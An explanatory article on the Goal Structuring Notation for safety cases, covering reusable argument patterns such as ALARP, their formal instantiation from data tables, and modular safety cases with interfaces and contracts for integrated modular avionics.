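# Safety Case Patterns and Modular Safety Cases in the Goal Structuring Notation

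## What is a GSN safety case, and why would anyone reuse or divide one?

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Industries such as railways, defence and nuclear power have rules that call for one. The developer or operator normally writes it before the system first runs, and has to keep it accurate while the system is in use. Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for these arguments, in the 1990s. Two later extensions help engineers reuse arguments. A safety case pattern is an argument template that engineers fill in for each new system. A module is a part of a safety case that one team can maintain on its own, with a declared interface to the rest.

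Safety cases predate GSN, with roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, according to the brief research history in *Safety Cases*. Tim Kelly, the York computer scientist whose doctoral thesis set out the GSN method, ties their wider adoption to accidents such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that safety standards existed in both cases, but the designers and operators had not shown that they had thought about safety systematically. Later regulations required operators to argue that their systems were safe, not just follow the regulator's construction code.

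Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, splits a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the safety requirements that the system has to meet. The evidence is what engineers have learned about the system from study, analysis and testing. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the objectives, and the context is the basis on which that reasoning holds, such as the system's operating role or the list of hazards considered. No claim of safety means much without context. Kelly's example in the 2003 paper is a house brick, which is hard to argue is safe without saying what someone will do with it.

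In practice, the argument tends to be missing. Kelly describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost no explanation of why the analysis shows the system to be safe. A document without that argument is not a safety case, even if it is titled one. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, the 1995 paper that presented goal structuring, report that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument, which was often convincing. They did not think that most safety cases of the time were flawed, but they thought the writers should have done this work for the reader.

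### The core notation

GSN puts the argument on the page as a diagram of boxes and arrows. The current definition is in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which has six core elements:

| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a set of sub-goals supports a goal | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
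| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | "All identified system hazards" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement with no support, which the argument takes as true | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" |

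(SIL stands for safety integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously developers must build a piece of software or equipment.)

Two kinds of link join the elements. SupportedBy, a line with a solid arrowhead, shows the reasoning. It can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It cannot run from a strategy to a solution, so there is always a claim for the evidence to support. Older York papers call this link SolvedBy. InContextOf, a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. No chain of links may lead from a goal back to itself, which rules out circular arguments, at least on the diagram.

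When goals G2 and G3 are placed beneath goal G1, the author is asserting that G1 is true if G2 and G3 are both true. A strategy added between them explains this step without changing the logic. A context or an assumption applies to the element it is attached to and to the whole argument beneath it, while a justification applies only to the element itself.

A hollow diamond at the foot of a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has deliberately left out its support. The diamond lets readers tell open claims from finished ones, which matters once people share partly built arguments.

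Using GSN does not make an argument sound. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must judge whether the support is adequate.

### A small control system

Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, illustrate the notation with a control system that has three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. They call the example heavily simplified. Its goals, with the evidence for each in brackets, run as follows:

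- The control system is safe.
  - All identified hazards are gone or sufficiently mitigated.
    - H1 can no longer occur (formal verification).
    - H2 has a probability below 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year (fault tree analysis).
    - H3 has a probability below 1 × 10⁻³ a year (fault tree analysis).
  - The software's development met an integrity level appropriate to the hazards.
    - The primary protection system met level 4 (process evidence).
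    - The secondary protection system met level 2 (process evidence).

The first branch is about the hazards. Its context is a list of hazards from a functional hazard analysis (a study of how each of the system's functions could cause harm) and a set of tolerability targets that define "sufficiently". The claim about H1 is absolute, and its evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The other two claims are numerical and are supported by fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it and adds up their probabilities. The justification attached to the one-in-a-million figure for H2 is that this is the limit for catastrophic hazards.

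The second branch concerns the process used to build the software. Its context is the same list of hazards, plus the guidelines that define each integrity level. Kelly and McDermid return to the example in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, where they explain that the evidence would be things like audits of the tools and tests. Kelly notes that engineers generally regard an argument from process as weaker than one from the product, but it can add confidence alongside a direct argument.

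Laying out the argument this way lets a reader look for weaknesses. The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses a version of the same example and suggests asking why the primary system should be at level 4 and the secondary at level 2, since nothing in the diagram shows that the split suits the hazards. The target for H3 is also a thousand times looser than the one for H2 and has no justification, so a reader has to check the tolerability targets to find out whether H3 is less severe. The top goal, "Control System is Safe", is weak too. In its guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the UK Ministry of Defence treats "System X is acceptably Safe" as a weaker claim than one that names the operating concept, and the top goal here does not even include "acceptably". Finally, both branches rest on one hazard analysis, so if that analysis missed a fourth hazard, the system could be dangerous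 even if every box in the diagram were true.

### Copying arguments from project to project

A company that builds engine controllers will make much the same argument for each new one, so its engineers copy. Wilson and colleagues had already noticed this in 1995. Drawing on experience in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, they wrote that companies repeated a lot of information across their safety cases but seldom reused it systematically or cheaply. Kelly and McDermid describe the usual method as cutting and pasting text from an old safety case into a new one, and list six things that go wrong:

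- Engineers miss chances to reuse a good argument, because it is hard to spot where one would fit.
- Reuse is ad hoc, so a project manager cannot predict it or plan around it.
- Arguments end up where they do not belong. The new system's context may differ a little from the old one's, and the difference may undermine a critical assumption.
- Nobody can trace where an argument has gone. If it turns out to be faulty, the fault may already have spread to other safety cases.
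- Teams argue the same point in slightly different ways for no good reason, which makes it harder to claim a mature process.
- Know-how gets lost, because there is no medium for recording what a good safety argument looks like.

The list comes from first-hand observation of industry, without a count of how often each problem occurs. Most of the items concern cost and management, but misplaced and untraceable arguments are dangerous. The control-system example shows how easily they can arise. Suppose an engineer copies the whole hazard branch into the safety case for the next controller. The text still reads well, but the formal verification covered the old software, the fault trees were based on the old components, and a failure that was a nuisance in the old installation might be catastrophic in the new one.

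Software developers have made the same mistake with code. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in June 1996. Its inertial reference system ran software from Ariane 4, and the fault was in a function that only Ariane 4 needed.

Kelly and McDermid proposed writing down the reusable part of an argument as a pattern, along with where it applies and where it does not.

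### Changing one part and reassessing the whole

The other problem appears after the safety case is finished. Systems stay in service for decades, and in that time regulators may add requirements after an accident, operators may want to run a plant past its planned lifetime, or a component may fail more often than predicted. Some changes are hard to notice. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in a train cab that sounds more often than it needs to, until the driver learns to cancel it without thinking. The equipment has not changed, but the safety case's assumption that drivers would respond to the buzzer is no longer true.

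Because the parts of a safety case depend on one another, a single change can set off many more, which Kelly and McDermid call a ripple effect. Under their rules for tracing it through a goal structure, a change to a piece of evidence casts doubt on the goals that rely on it, then on the goals above those, and so on upwards. A change to a context casts doubt on the element it is attached to and everything below that element, and the doubt then spreads upwards in the same way.

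In the control-system example, an error in the fault tree for H3 casts doubt on the H3 goal, the hazard goal above it, and the claim that the system is safe. It does not directly affect the software branch. But if a redesign forces a new hazard analysis, both branches lose their context, and engineers must review every goal and item of evidence in the diagram. The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify the elements a change might affect, and a safety engineer then decides which of those effects matter.

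Good design of the argument can limit the damage. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a reactor trip system that has to respond within five seconds. Code analysis puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, but the analysis tool turns out to have a flaw. The five-second claim still has support because separate test results also show that the system meets the limit, with time to spare. The engineer could accept the weaker argument for a while, though rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably better. One analysis often uses results from another, but a goal structure does not normally record those dependencies, so engineers have to trace them separately.

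For some systems, tracing the effects of a change is not enough. Traditional certification treats an aircraft system as a fixed whole with a single safety case. In Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA), an aircraft computing design in which many applications share common, reconfigurable hardware, there may be no single fixed configuration. Kelly explains in the 2001 report that justifying every possible configuration in advance is far too expensive for all but the smallest systems, but justifying only one means that later changes need completely new safety cases, which removes the flexibility that was the reason for choosing IMA.

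The proposed solution was to divide the safety case into modules that roughly follow the structure of the system. Kelly gives two reasons for this in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*. Separate teams can work on separate modules at the same time, and a change inside one module can be kept from affecting the others, provided that the module still delivers what they rely on. This condition is hard to meet because safety is a property of the whole system, and the system's parts interact.

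### From York to a community standard

The University of York's impact case study, *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, describes how GSN came out of two York research projects on tools for managing safety arguments, ASAM and ASAM-II. In the first project, researchers tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to safety cases. Industrial users needed something that worked at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with goal hierarchies from requirements engineering. Papers in 1994 and 1995 introduced the approach but did not settle the notation's definition, and early industrial users applied it inconsistently.

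Kelly and McDermid (1997) introduced patterns in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, a paper for the SAFECOMP conference on computer safety. Kelly's 1998 thesis gave GSN clearer meanings and a step-by-step method. In 2000 two defence companies, QinetiQ and BAE Systems, asked York to extend the notation to modular safety cases for IMA, and Kelly's report on the subject is dated May 2001.

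For its first two decades GSN had no standard. Users from industry and universities began to write one in 2007 and published the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 1)* in November 2011. Version 2, from January 2018, made clarifications and minor corrections. Version 3, from May 2021, made larger changes, developing the modular notation and adding ways to record confidence in an argument and challenges to it. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains the standard, and Version 3 is still the latest as of December 2026.

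The opening declarations of Versions 2 and 3 of the standard mistakenly date Kelly's thesis to 1988. Kelly only joined York as a research student in 1994, and the reference list in Version 3 gives the correct year, 1998.

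## How does a safety case pattern work?

Kelly and McDermid borrowed the idea of a pattern from software designers, who had borrowed it from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander studied why people enjoy some buildings and streets more than others, and tried to write down the reasons so that other builders could reuse them. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a courtyard. In a good one, people pass through on their way somewhere, the seat faces something worth looking at, such as a fountain, and the far exit lets in light and offers a view. People have no reason to go into a courtyard with one entrance, no focal point and three solid walls.

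Gamma and colleagues' 1995 book *Design Patterns* described each software design pattern under the same headings, including its intent, the conditions it needs and its consequences. Kelly and McDermid adopted these headings for safety arguments and extended GSN so that a diagram could contain blanks and options. They regard the diagram alone as only half of a pattern. In *Assurance of System Safety*, a 2019 survey of design and argument patterns, Gleirscher and Kugele likewise write that how reusable a pattern is depends on how well it is documented.

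### Blanks, repeats and choices

One of Kelly and McDermid's simplest diagrams sets out the argument that a system is safe because each of its functions is. The top goal reads "{System X} is Safe". The curly brackets mark a placeholder, and a small triangle under the box shows that someone still has to fill it in. Below the goal, a strategy leads to "{Function Y} is safe" along a line with a solid ball. The ball means that the author repeats the branch, here once for each of the n safety-related functions. The author also has to address interactions between functions, and can claim either that there are none or that they cause no hazards. A solid diamond marks a choice like this, with a label such as "1 of 2".

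A hollow ball marks a branch that the author may leave out. If a box has both a triangle and core GSN's hollow diamond, the author must fill it in and then support it. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2021 standard, a solid ball without a number means one or more branches, and an author who wants to allow none has to write that, for example as "0..x". An unlabelled choice allows one or more of the alternatives.

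### The written definition

The standard lists twelve topics for a pattern's definition but does not prescribe a format. Kelly's ALARP pattern, from February 1997, has an entry for each topic. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the principle that developers should keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

| Topic | What it records | Entry in the ALARP pattern |
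|---|---|---|
| Name | A meaningful label, plus any aliases | ALARP, or "Risk Reduction Argument Pattern" |
| Intent | What the pattern aims to achieve | A framework for arguing that identified risks meet the ALARP principle |
| Motivation | Why someone wrote it | To treat hazards differently according to their risk |
| Structure | The GSN diagram | Twelve goals, five contexts and one solution |
| Participants | The role of each element | For example, context C5 defines "disproportionate" |
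| Collaboration | How the elements work together | The three risk classes must cover every identified risk |
| Applicability | Where the pattern fits and what information it needs | Settings that accept ALARP, with a hazard list and four definitions |
| Consequences | What work remains afterwards | Six kinds of goal that still need support |
| Implementation | How to apply it, with known pitfalls | Fill in the hazard list and risk definitions first |
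| Examples | Sample applications | "TBD" |
| Known uses | Real applications | An industrial press |
| Related patterns | Patterns with a similar purpose | An argument from hazard mitigation |

The applicability and consequences entries matter most for safety. An argument that uses the wrong pattern can still read well, whereas code built on the wrong design pattern may fail a test. Kelly and McDermid therefore think it may be more important to record where a safety pattern does not apply than where it does. The ALARP pattern, for instance, would be a poor fit under a regulator that sets a fixed limit on risk and does not accept arguments about cost. The consequences entry lists the claims that still need support, because the diagram looks finished once an engineer has filled in all the names.

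### The ALARP pattern on a factory gate

Suppose a company is writing a safety case for a powered gate at a factory entrance. Its engineers have identified five hazards:

- H1: the gate closes on a pedestrian (intolerable risk).
- H2: the gate closes on a vehicle (tolerable).
- H3: the gap at the hinge traps someone's hand (tolerable).
- H4: an electrician gets a shock during maintenance (tolerable).
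- H5: a rough edge scratches someone (negligible).

They start with the contexts: the hazard list and the definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible". The top goal, G1, is that the gate's hazards meet the ALARP principle. The goals beneath it are that the gate has no intolerable risks (G2), that all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable (G3), and that the remaining risks are negligible (G4).

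The pattern gives two ways to support G2. If the engineers had never found an intolerable risk, they could point to the hazard log. Because H1's risk was intolerable, they have to use G5, the claim that they have dealt with that risk. They can do so by eliminating the hazard (G6) or reducing the risk. They slow the gate down and fit a pressure-sensitive edge, which makes the risk tolerable (G7). H1 then needs its own copy of G8, the claim that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, as do H2, H3 and H4. Each copy of G8 is supported by G10, G11 and G12.

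The engineers now have 14 goals to support:

| Goal | Claim | Hazards | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | The risk is now at a tolerable level | H1 | 1 |
| G10 | The hazard is necessarily present, because of some benefit | H1 to H4 | 4 |
| G11 | The company has taken measures to reduce the risk | H1 to H4 | 4 |
| G12 | Reducing the risk further needs disproportionate expense | H1 to H4 | 4 |
| G9 | The risk is negligible | H5 | 1 |

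If they could eliminate H1, say by giving pedestrians a separate entrance, there would be 11: one copy of G6, three each of G10 to G12, and one of G9.

The pattern helps least with G12. The company has fitted a cover to the hinge, but a sliding gate would remove the gap completely. Suppose the sliding gate costs £8,000 more and would prevent one broken finger in twenty years. Whether the extra cost is disproportionate depends on C5, a definition the pattern leaves blank. Gleirscher and Kugele report that regulations in Britain and Australia use the phrase "grossly disproportionate", which favours spending the money but gives no figure. Kelly and McDermid warn that without an agreed stopping point, teams will put very different amounts of effort into risks of the same level.

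The pattern also has no goal claiming that the hazard list is complete, and none about the total risk. Four tolerable risks could add up to more than the regulator would accept, and an engineer would have to notice this without help from the diagram.

Patterns can contain mistakes. In the implementation notes, Kelly and McDermid wrote that the hazard log is enough if no "tolerable" risks were ever present, where the structure clearly requires "intolerable". This slip is obvious, but a less obvious one could spread to every safety case that used the pattern.

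### Catalogues

Patterns range in size from the functional breakdown, which can organise a whole safety case, to small patterns that deal with the claims one type of evidence can support. Some work in any industry, and others only make sense under one regulator's rules. Kelly's 1998 thesis collected a first set, which covered unconnected parts of arguments and did not deal specifically with software. Weaver's 2003 thesis offered software patterns that fitted together. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, criticise that set for concentrating on known failure modes and for leaving little room for new design techniques.

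Their own catalogue has five patterns, which link to form a single argument about a system's software. The high-level pattern starts with the claim that {software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}. The argument then branches for each hazard the software could contribute to, and under each hazard for each way the software could contribute. A side claim, argued in a separate module, is that this list of contributions is complete and correct.

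The software contribution pattern then follows each contribution through the tiers of the design, from high-level requirements down towards code. At each tier, the author gives evidence that the software satisfies each safety requirement, traces the requirement to the next tier, or does both. The diagram has a loop here because the argument repeats at each tier.

Suppose the factory gate must stop within 0.5 seconds of touching an obstacle. At the next tier, the designers allow 0.1 seconds for the sensor software and 0.4 for the motor control software. The requirements identification pattern supports the claim that the new requirements adequately capture the old one. The hazardous contribution pattern supports the claim that the designers have dealt with any dangerous failures the new tier introduces, such as a lost message between the two components. The fifth pattern is a variant of the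 software contribution pattern that lets authors group a long list of requirements, for example by component.

Authors may leave out the claims about requirements and new failures at some tiers, or replace them with assumptions. Hawkins and Kelly warn that an assumption gives significantly less assurance, and recommend justifying the decision. The catalogue leaves detailed guidance on showing that software satisfies a requirement for future work. Its consequences entry for the hazardous contribution pattern lists three goals that are not in the pattern's diagram, so an engineer using the entry as a checklist could miss the goals the diagram does contain.

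The Safety-Critical Systems Club keeps an online collection of 24 published patterns. Five are by Hawkins and Kelly. Twelve more cover software failure modes and also form a chain. The safety case author classifies each dangerous failure as omission (the software fails to act), commission (it acts when it should not), early, late or a wrong value, and then argues that the failure cannot occur, that something else will handle it, or both. The remaining seven include ALARP, fault tree evidence and two patterns for making an argument more resilient, one by leaving a safety margin and the other by using diverse evidence. The Club notes that some of the material needs updating to match the current standard.

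Secrecy also limits what a catalogue can hold. The collection has a pattern for defence in depth, one of the naval nuclear programme's safety principles. Kelly named patterns for several other principles in his thesis but withheld them because the material was classified, according to *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications*, a 2015 report by Denney and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center.

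### Patterns for AI

York researchers have also written patterns for machine learning, as part of a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has its own pattern, and the documents and test results from that stage fill in the pattern's placeholders. Their example is a road-sign detector, which might miss a stop sign or confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one. The method is mainly for models that developers train on labelled data before deployment, and does not focus on large language models.

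*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes argument "templates" and "sketches" that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have built for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One template is for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills, based on evaluations of what it can do. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer four patterns for AI in a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. They address capabilities that developers discover only after training, the lack of agreed right answers to test against, model updates, and decisions based on risk thresholds. Updates make reuse particularly difficult because a supplier can change a model without the system owner's knowledge, and the argument may then describe a model that is no longer running. Where there are no agreed right answers,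 the author can argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or system it replaces, though Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody certified the old arrangement as safe.

### Filling in a pattern from data

A delivered safety case should normally have no placeholders left. The 2021 standard makes one exception, for template arguments. An author may deliver the diagram with its placeholders as long as a reference at the top leads to the data that fills them. (Lee and colleagues use "template" differently, for the blueprint of a whole safety case.)

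The standard's example adapts Hawkins and Kelly's high-level pattern to two aircraft systems. For the fuel control software, the table lists two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion, with three software contributions to the first and two to the second. The template needs only one branch and five table rows to represent these, whereas drawing them in full would require a large, repetitive diagram.

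The data must fill every placeholder and determine every repeat, option and choice, and the template cannot contain undeveloped goals. If a branch does not end in evidence, the argument must continue elsewhere. The brake control rows in the example still have "TBD" under contributions, which the Club allows in a draft but not in a published argument. A blank cell is harder to interpret because a reader may not know whether the author left it empty on purpose.

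Software can fill in a pattern only if the pattern has an exact meaning. Denney and Pai (2013), in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, found that existing tools only copied the diagram, so users had to replace the abstract parts by hand. They blamed this partly on the informal definitions. For example, they read an unlabelled solid ball in the 2011 standard as zero or more branches, whereas the 2021 version requires at least one. The 2011 standard also did not define loops, although some published patterns used them.

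Denney and Pai define a pattern as a tuple ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩. N is the set of boxes and → is the set of links between them. The labels l give each box's type and text, and p gives its placeholder and the type of value that belongs there. The permitted range for each repeat is given by m, and the range for each choice by c. An instance is any complete argument produced by filling placeholders, making choices, copying repeated branches and unrolling loops. The meaning of the pattern is the set of all its instances.

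They also rule out some patterns. Every loop must have an exit, and a repeated branch must lead to a placeholder, because otherwise the data would not determine how many copies to make. The 2015 report adds that no box in an instance may have two parents. The strict form of the definition also forbids direct links between goals, which would exclude Kelly's ALARP diagram, but their software also accepts a looser form.

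The data comes in a table with a column for each placeholder. Each row after the first also needs a join point, the place in the argument where its contents attach. A simplified table for the gate's stopping requirement, using Denney and Pai's pattern for breaking down requirements, might look like this:

| Join point | Requirement | Lower-level requirements | Verification method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
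| (start) | R1: gate stops within 0.5 s of contact | R1.1, R1.2 | | |
| R1.1: sensor reports contact within 0.1 s | | | Bench test | Report 1 |
| R1.2: motor stops within 0.4 s of the signal | | | Bench test | Report 2 |

The algorithm works through the table row by row. From the first row, it creates a goal for R1, a strategy and two sub-goals. For the second row, it finds the sub-goal for R1.1 and attaches the test and its report, along with any fixed text the pattern has in between. It then does the same for R1.2. Denney and Pai sketch a proof that if the pattern obeys their rules and the table fits the pattern, the result is always an instance of the pattern, or part of one if the table is incomplete.

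Denney and Pai built this into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety arguments. AdvoCATE can fill in a pattern from a table or prompt the user for each value. They demonstrated this on a claim about the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft. As of the 2015 report, the algorithm could not handle boxes with several placeholders, and they had not written automatic checks for all of their rules.

The proof guarantees the structure of the argument, but the gate could still be dangerous. Suppose both test reports are accurate, but the controller takes 0.2 seconds to pass the sensor's signal to the motor. The gate could then take 0.7 seconds to stop. R1 would be false, even though both sub-goals are true and the diagram is well formed. Denney and Pai hope automation will let reviewers look for fallacies in the short pattern without reading the much larger finished argument. A reviewer who checked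 only the pattern would miss this mistake, because it is in the data.

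## How can a safety case be assembled from separate modules?

A filled-in pattern still describes one fixed system, and an aircraft with Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) may not have a fixed configuration. In older aircraft, each function, such as the autopilot, has its own computer. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains that this "federated" design is expensive because it duplicates equipment, but the separation stops faults from spreading and lets engineers argue about each function more or less independently. IMA puts many functions on shared computers, and engineers can move them or add more later.

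If ten applications can each run on any of five processors, there are almost ten million ways to allocate them. That is too many to argue for one by one, but engineers would lose IMA's flexibility if the safety case covered only one. With the modules that Kelly proposed in 2001, they could replace part of the argument when they replaced part of the system.

### What a module declares

Other teams can rely on a module only if they know its claims and the conditions under which those claims hold. Kelly therefore gives each module an interface with seven parts. His example is the top-level argument for a system with three functions, A, B and C. The argument is that the system is acceptably safe because each function is safe and the functions are independent of one another.

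| Part of the interface | Entry for the top-level module |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals the module supports | System X is acceptably safe |
| 2. Evidence it presents | None |
| 3. Context it defines | The list of safety-related functions |
| 4. Goals that still need support | Function C is acceptably safe |
| 5. Goals argued in other named modules | Functions A and B are acceptably safe; all functions are independent |
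| 6. Evidence presented in other modules | None |
| 7. Context defined in other modules | None |

The claims about function B and independence are away goals, which repeat a claim from another module and name the module that contains the argument for it. The independence claim is attached to the strategy as context. A justification could have been used there instead, but it would only be a statement, without the full argument that an away goal leads to. For function A, the diagram refers to a whole module rather than a particular goal in it. Nobody has yet decided which module will support function C.

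Module authors choose which goals to make public and can keep intermediate ones private. In Kelly's version, they must still list all context and evidence, however deep in the argument it appears, because a hidden assumption could conflict with another module.

The interface resembles rely-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones described in 1983 for programs that run at the same time. A programmer shows that a program guarantees certain results as long as it can rely on certain behaviour from the others. In a safety case module, part 1 is the guarantee, and parts 4 to 7 are what the module relies on. The evidence and context in parts 2 and 3 must not contradict anything in the other modules.

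In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2021 standard, the interface has six parts instead of seven. The standard also allows a module to have several interfaces, so a supplier can share its claims without revealing a confidential argument. Authors must publish all the context relevant to a public goal, but only the evidence that they want other modules to be able to cite. As a result, an engineer who compares only the interfaces of two modules might not notice that the modules rest on contradictory fault analyses.

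### Joining the modules

Kelly's procedure for joining modules has three steps, and the 2021 standard adds a fourth:

1. **Match the goals.** Engineers compare the goals that need support in each module with the public goals in the other. Two modules may support each other, provided that this does not make the argument circular.
2. **Check consistency.** The context and evidence in the two modules must be compatible.
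3. **Resolve the cross-references.** Every away goal, and every other reference to another module, must point to something that exists there.
4. **Check that the support is sufficient.** The supporting goals must together be strong enough to establish the goal above them.

Software can do most of the cross-reference checking, but checking consistency is much harder. Kelly gives the example of a component's failure analysis in one module and a system fault tree in another. Both may model the same failure, and engineers must check whether they model it in the same way. One module's evidence may also depend on two components being independent when a system diagram in another module shows that they are not.

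Checking modules in pairs is not always enough. If three applications each need 40% of a processor's time, any two will fit but all three will not. In Kelly's procedure, engineers join two modules and then compare the third with the result, which gives them a chance to notice the conflict.

The factory gate example from the previous section would pass the first three steps and fail the fourth. The claims about its sensor and motor are relevant and do not contradict each other, but neither covers the controller's delay, so together they do not establish the stopping limit.

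The Club's example of a failed match is about operating days. A goal in one module must hold seven days a week, but the goal offered in support applies only from Monday to Friday. Even if the weekday evidence is excellent, the match is invalid because the support has to cover all the conditions in which the higher goal must hold. Showing that both contexts can be true at the same time, as they are on a Wednesday, is not enough.

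Kelly suggests ways to make modules easier to match. Authors should avoid making a module's context narrower than its argument requires, because a module that assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C is incompatible with one that assumes 20–30°C. They should ask other modules for the minimum they can accept rather than the ideal. They should also specify the result they need, such as separate memory for each application, but not the mechanism, so that a different supplier's hardware could provide it. However, a broad context requires evidence that covers all of it.

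### From away goals to contracts

Away goals are simple to use, but they "hard-wire" modules together. If module A has an away goal that refers to a goal in module B, engineers who reorganise B's argument may have to update that reference, even if A's own reasoning has not changed. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, explain that this defeats one of the main purposes of modules, limiting the effects of change. They represented a group of aerospace companies that had tried Kelly's method on an aircraft's mission computer.

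An author could leave the goal undeveloped, but then a reader cannot tell whether the argument is unfinished or another module will support it. Kelly's alternative was a safety case contract, a table that records which goals match, which context and evidence the engineers consider consistent, and which cross-references they have resolved. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the companies found the table hard to fill in. The companies were unsure what it should cover, and it had no place to explain why one goal supported another. The tables were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the argument could not see the links.

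They proposed writing the contract itself in GSN, as a special kind of module. In their example, the Applications module has the goal "Architecture prevents undesired communications between applications". The team responsible for the applications does not need to know how the computer does this. Its goal refers to a contract module, which contains:

- an away goal for the claim about undesired communications;
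- a strategy, and a justification for why the support is adequate;
- an away goal for "Partitioning", a claim argued in the Architecture module;
- the context that applies to each claim.

If the company later changes to a computer that separates applications in another way, engineers can rewrite the contract and leave the Applications module alone, though they still have to show that the new support is adequate. GSN forbids authors from placing support beneath an away goal, except in contract modules, because the argument for that goal belongs in another module. The Club included contract modules in the 2021 standard and recommends them where goals do not match exactly. Tables are still an option for simpler cases.

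The example also shows how easy it is to miss a limitation. A context low in the Architecture module restricts the partitioning argument to two partitions, p and q. An engineer who read only the "Partitioning" goal might assume that it covered every partition, but the contract would not support any claim about an application running in a third one. Fenn and colleagues therefore include restrictions from further down the argument, as well as context inherited from the goals above.

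Fenn and colleagues found context much harder to deal with than Kelly's consistency check suggests. Separate teams are unlikely to describe their context in the same terms. The Architecture module might refer to operating system modes that the applications team does not know about. The support can still be valid, but someone has to argue that partitioning prevents undesired communications in all the conditions that matter to the applications. The contexts must also be able to be true at the same time. Fenn and colleagues call the problem complex and say that it needs further work.

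The 2021 standard does not solve the problem of deciding what context to record for each module. The Safety-Critical Systems Club calls recording context perhaps the most critical part of using modules well, and says that deciding what to record is extremely difficult for complex systems. Checklists can help with familiar mistakes, such as mismatched units of measurement, but it is easier to miss subtler ones, such as using test evidence from a processor that runs at a different speed from the one in the aircraft.

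### A modular safety case for IMA

Kelly applied these ideas to a general safety argument for avionics by the defence researcher Clive Pygott. With two applications, A and B, the result has 14 modules. Ten are about the shared platform, and engineers would ideally write them only once. They cover:

- the top-level argument and the rules for permitted configurations;
- the compiler, the hardware, and access to memory, processor time and communications;
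- faults, reconfiguration, start-up and shutdown;
- unintended interference between applications, and the reliability of the channels they use to communicate.

The other four depend on the configuration. They contain the arguments for application A, application B, the interactions between them, and the specific configuration in use. One table in the report lists application A's module in both groups, which contradicts the text. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) gives a revised version that adds a module on timing and omits the table.

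The argument about interactions is split between modules. Suppose application A sends a reading to application B. Whether A might send the wrong reading depends on the applications, so engineers must argue about it for each configuration. Whether the data bus might corrupt the reading depends on the platform, so one argument can serve many configurations. The platform modules also cover unintended interactions, such as one application overwriting another's memory. Some faults involve both intended and unintended interactions. For example, a failed processor might flood the bus with messages, causing unintended interference through an intended connection.

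Kelly then worked out which modules would need attention after various changes:

| Change | Modules to write or revise | Other modules | Condition for leaving the others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify application A | Application A | 13 | Its interface stays the same |
| Add application C | New module for C; interactions; specific configuration | 12 | The interface of the interactions module stays the same |
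| Introduce a new type of hardware | Hardware and related modules, such as communication channels | Not counted | The new hardware provides the same guarantees |

Some changes would affect much more of the safety case. In a smaller example with four modules, Kelly considers a change to how the system manages memory, which might create new ways for applications to interfere with each other. The interactions module would certainly need revision, and so might the other three modules, which cover the two applications and the whole system.

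These are predictions from a design, and nobody measured them on a working aircraft. The number of modules is also a poor measure of the effort involved, since one module might take longer to revise than the other 13 combined. Engineers have to check that the interface has stayed the same, and that check could take a lot of work.

The figure of 12 for adding an application looks optimistic. A third application needs memory and processor time, so the resources module can stay unchanged only if its argument already allowed for one. Engineers may also have to add to the start-up argument if application C starts slowly. Pygott describes how a fast-starting application might report a slower one as failed just because it has not sent any messages yet. The system could then use up spare processors replacing applications that work.

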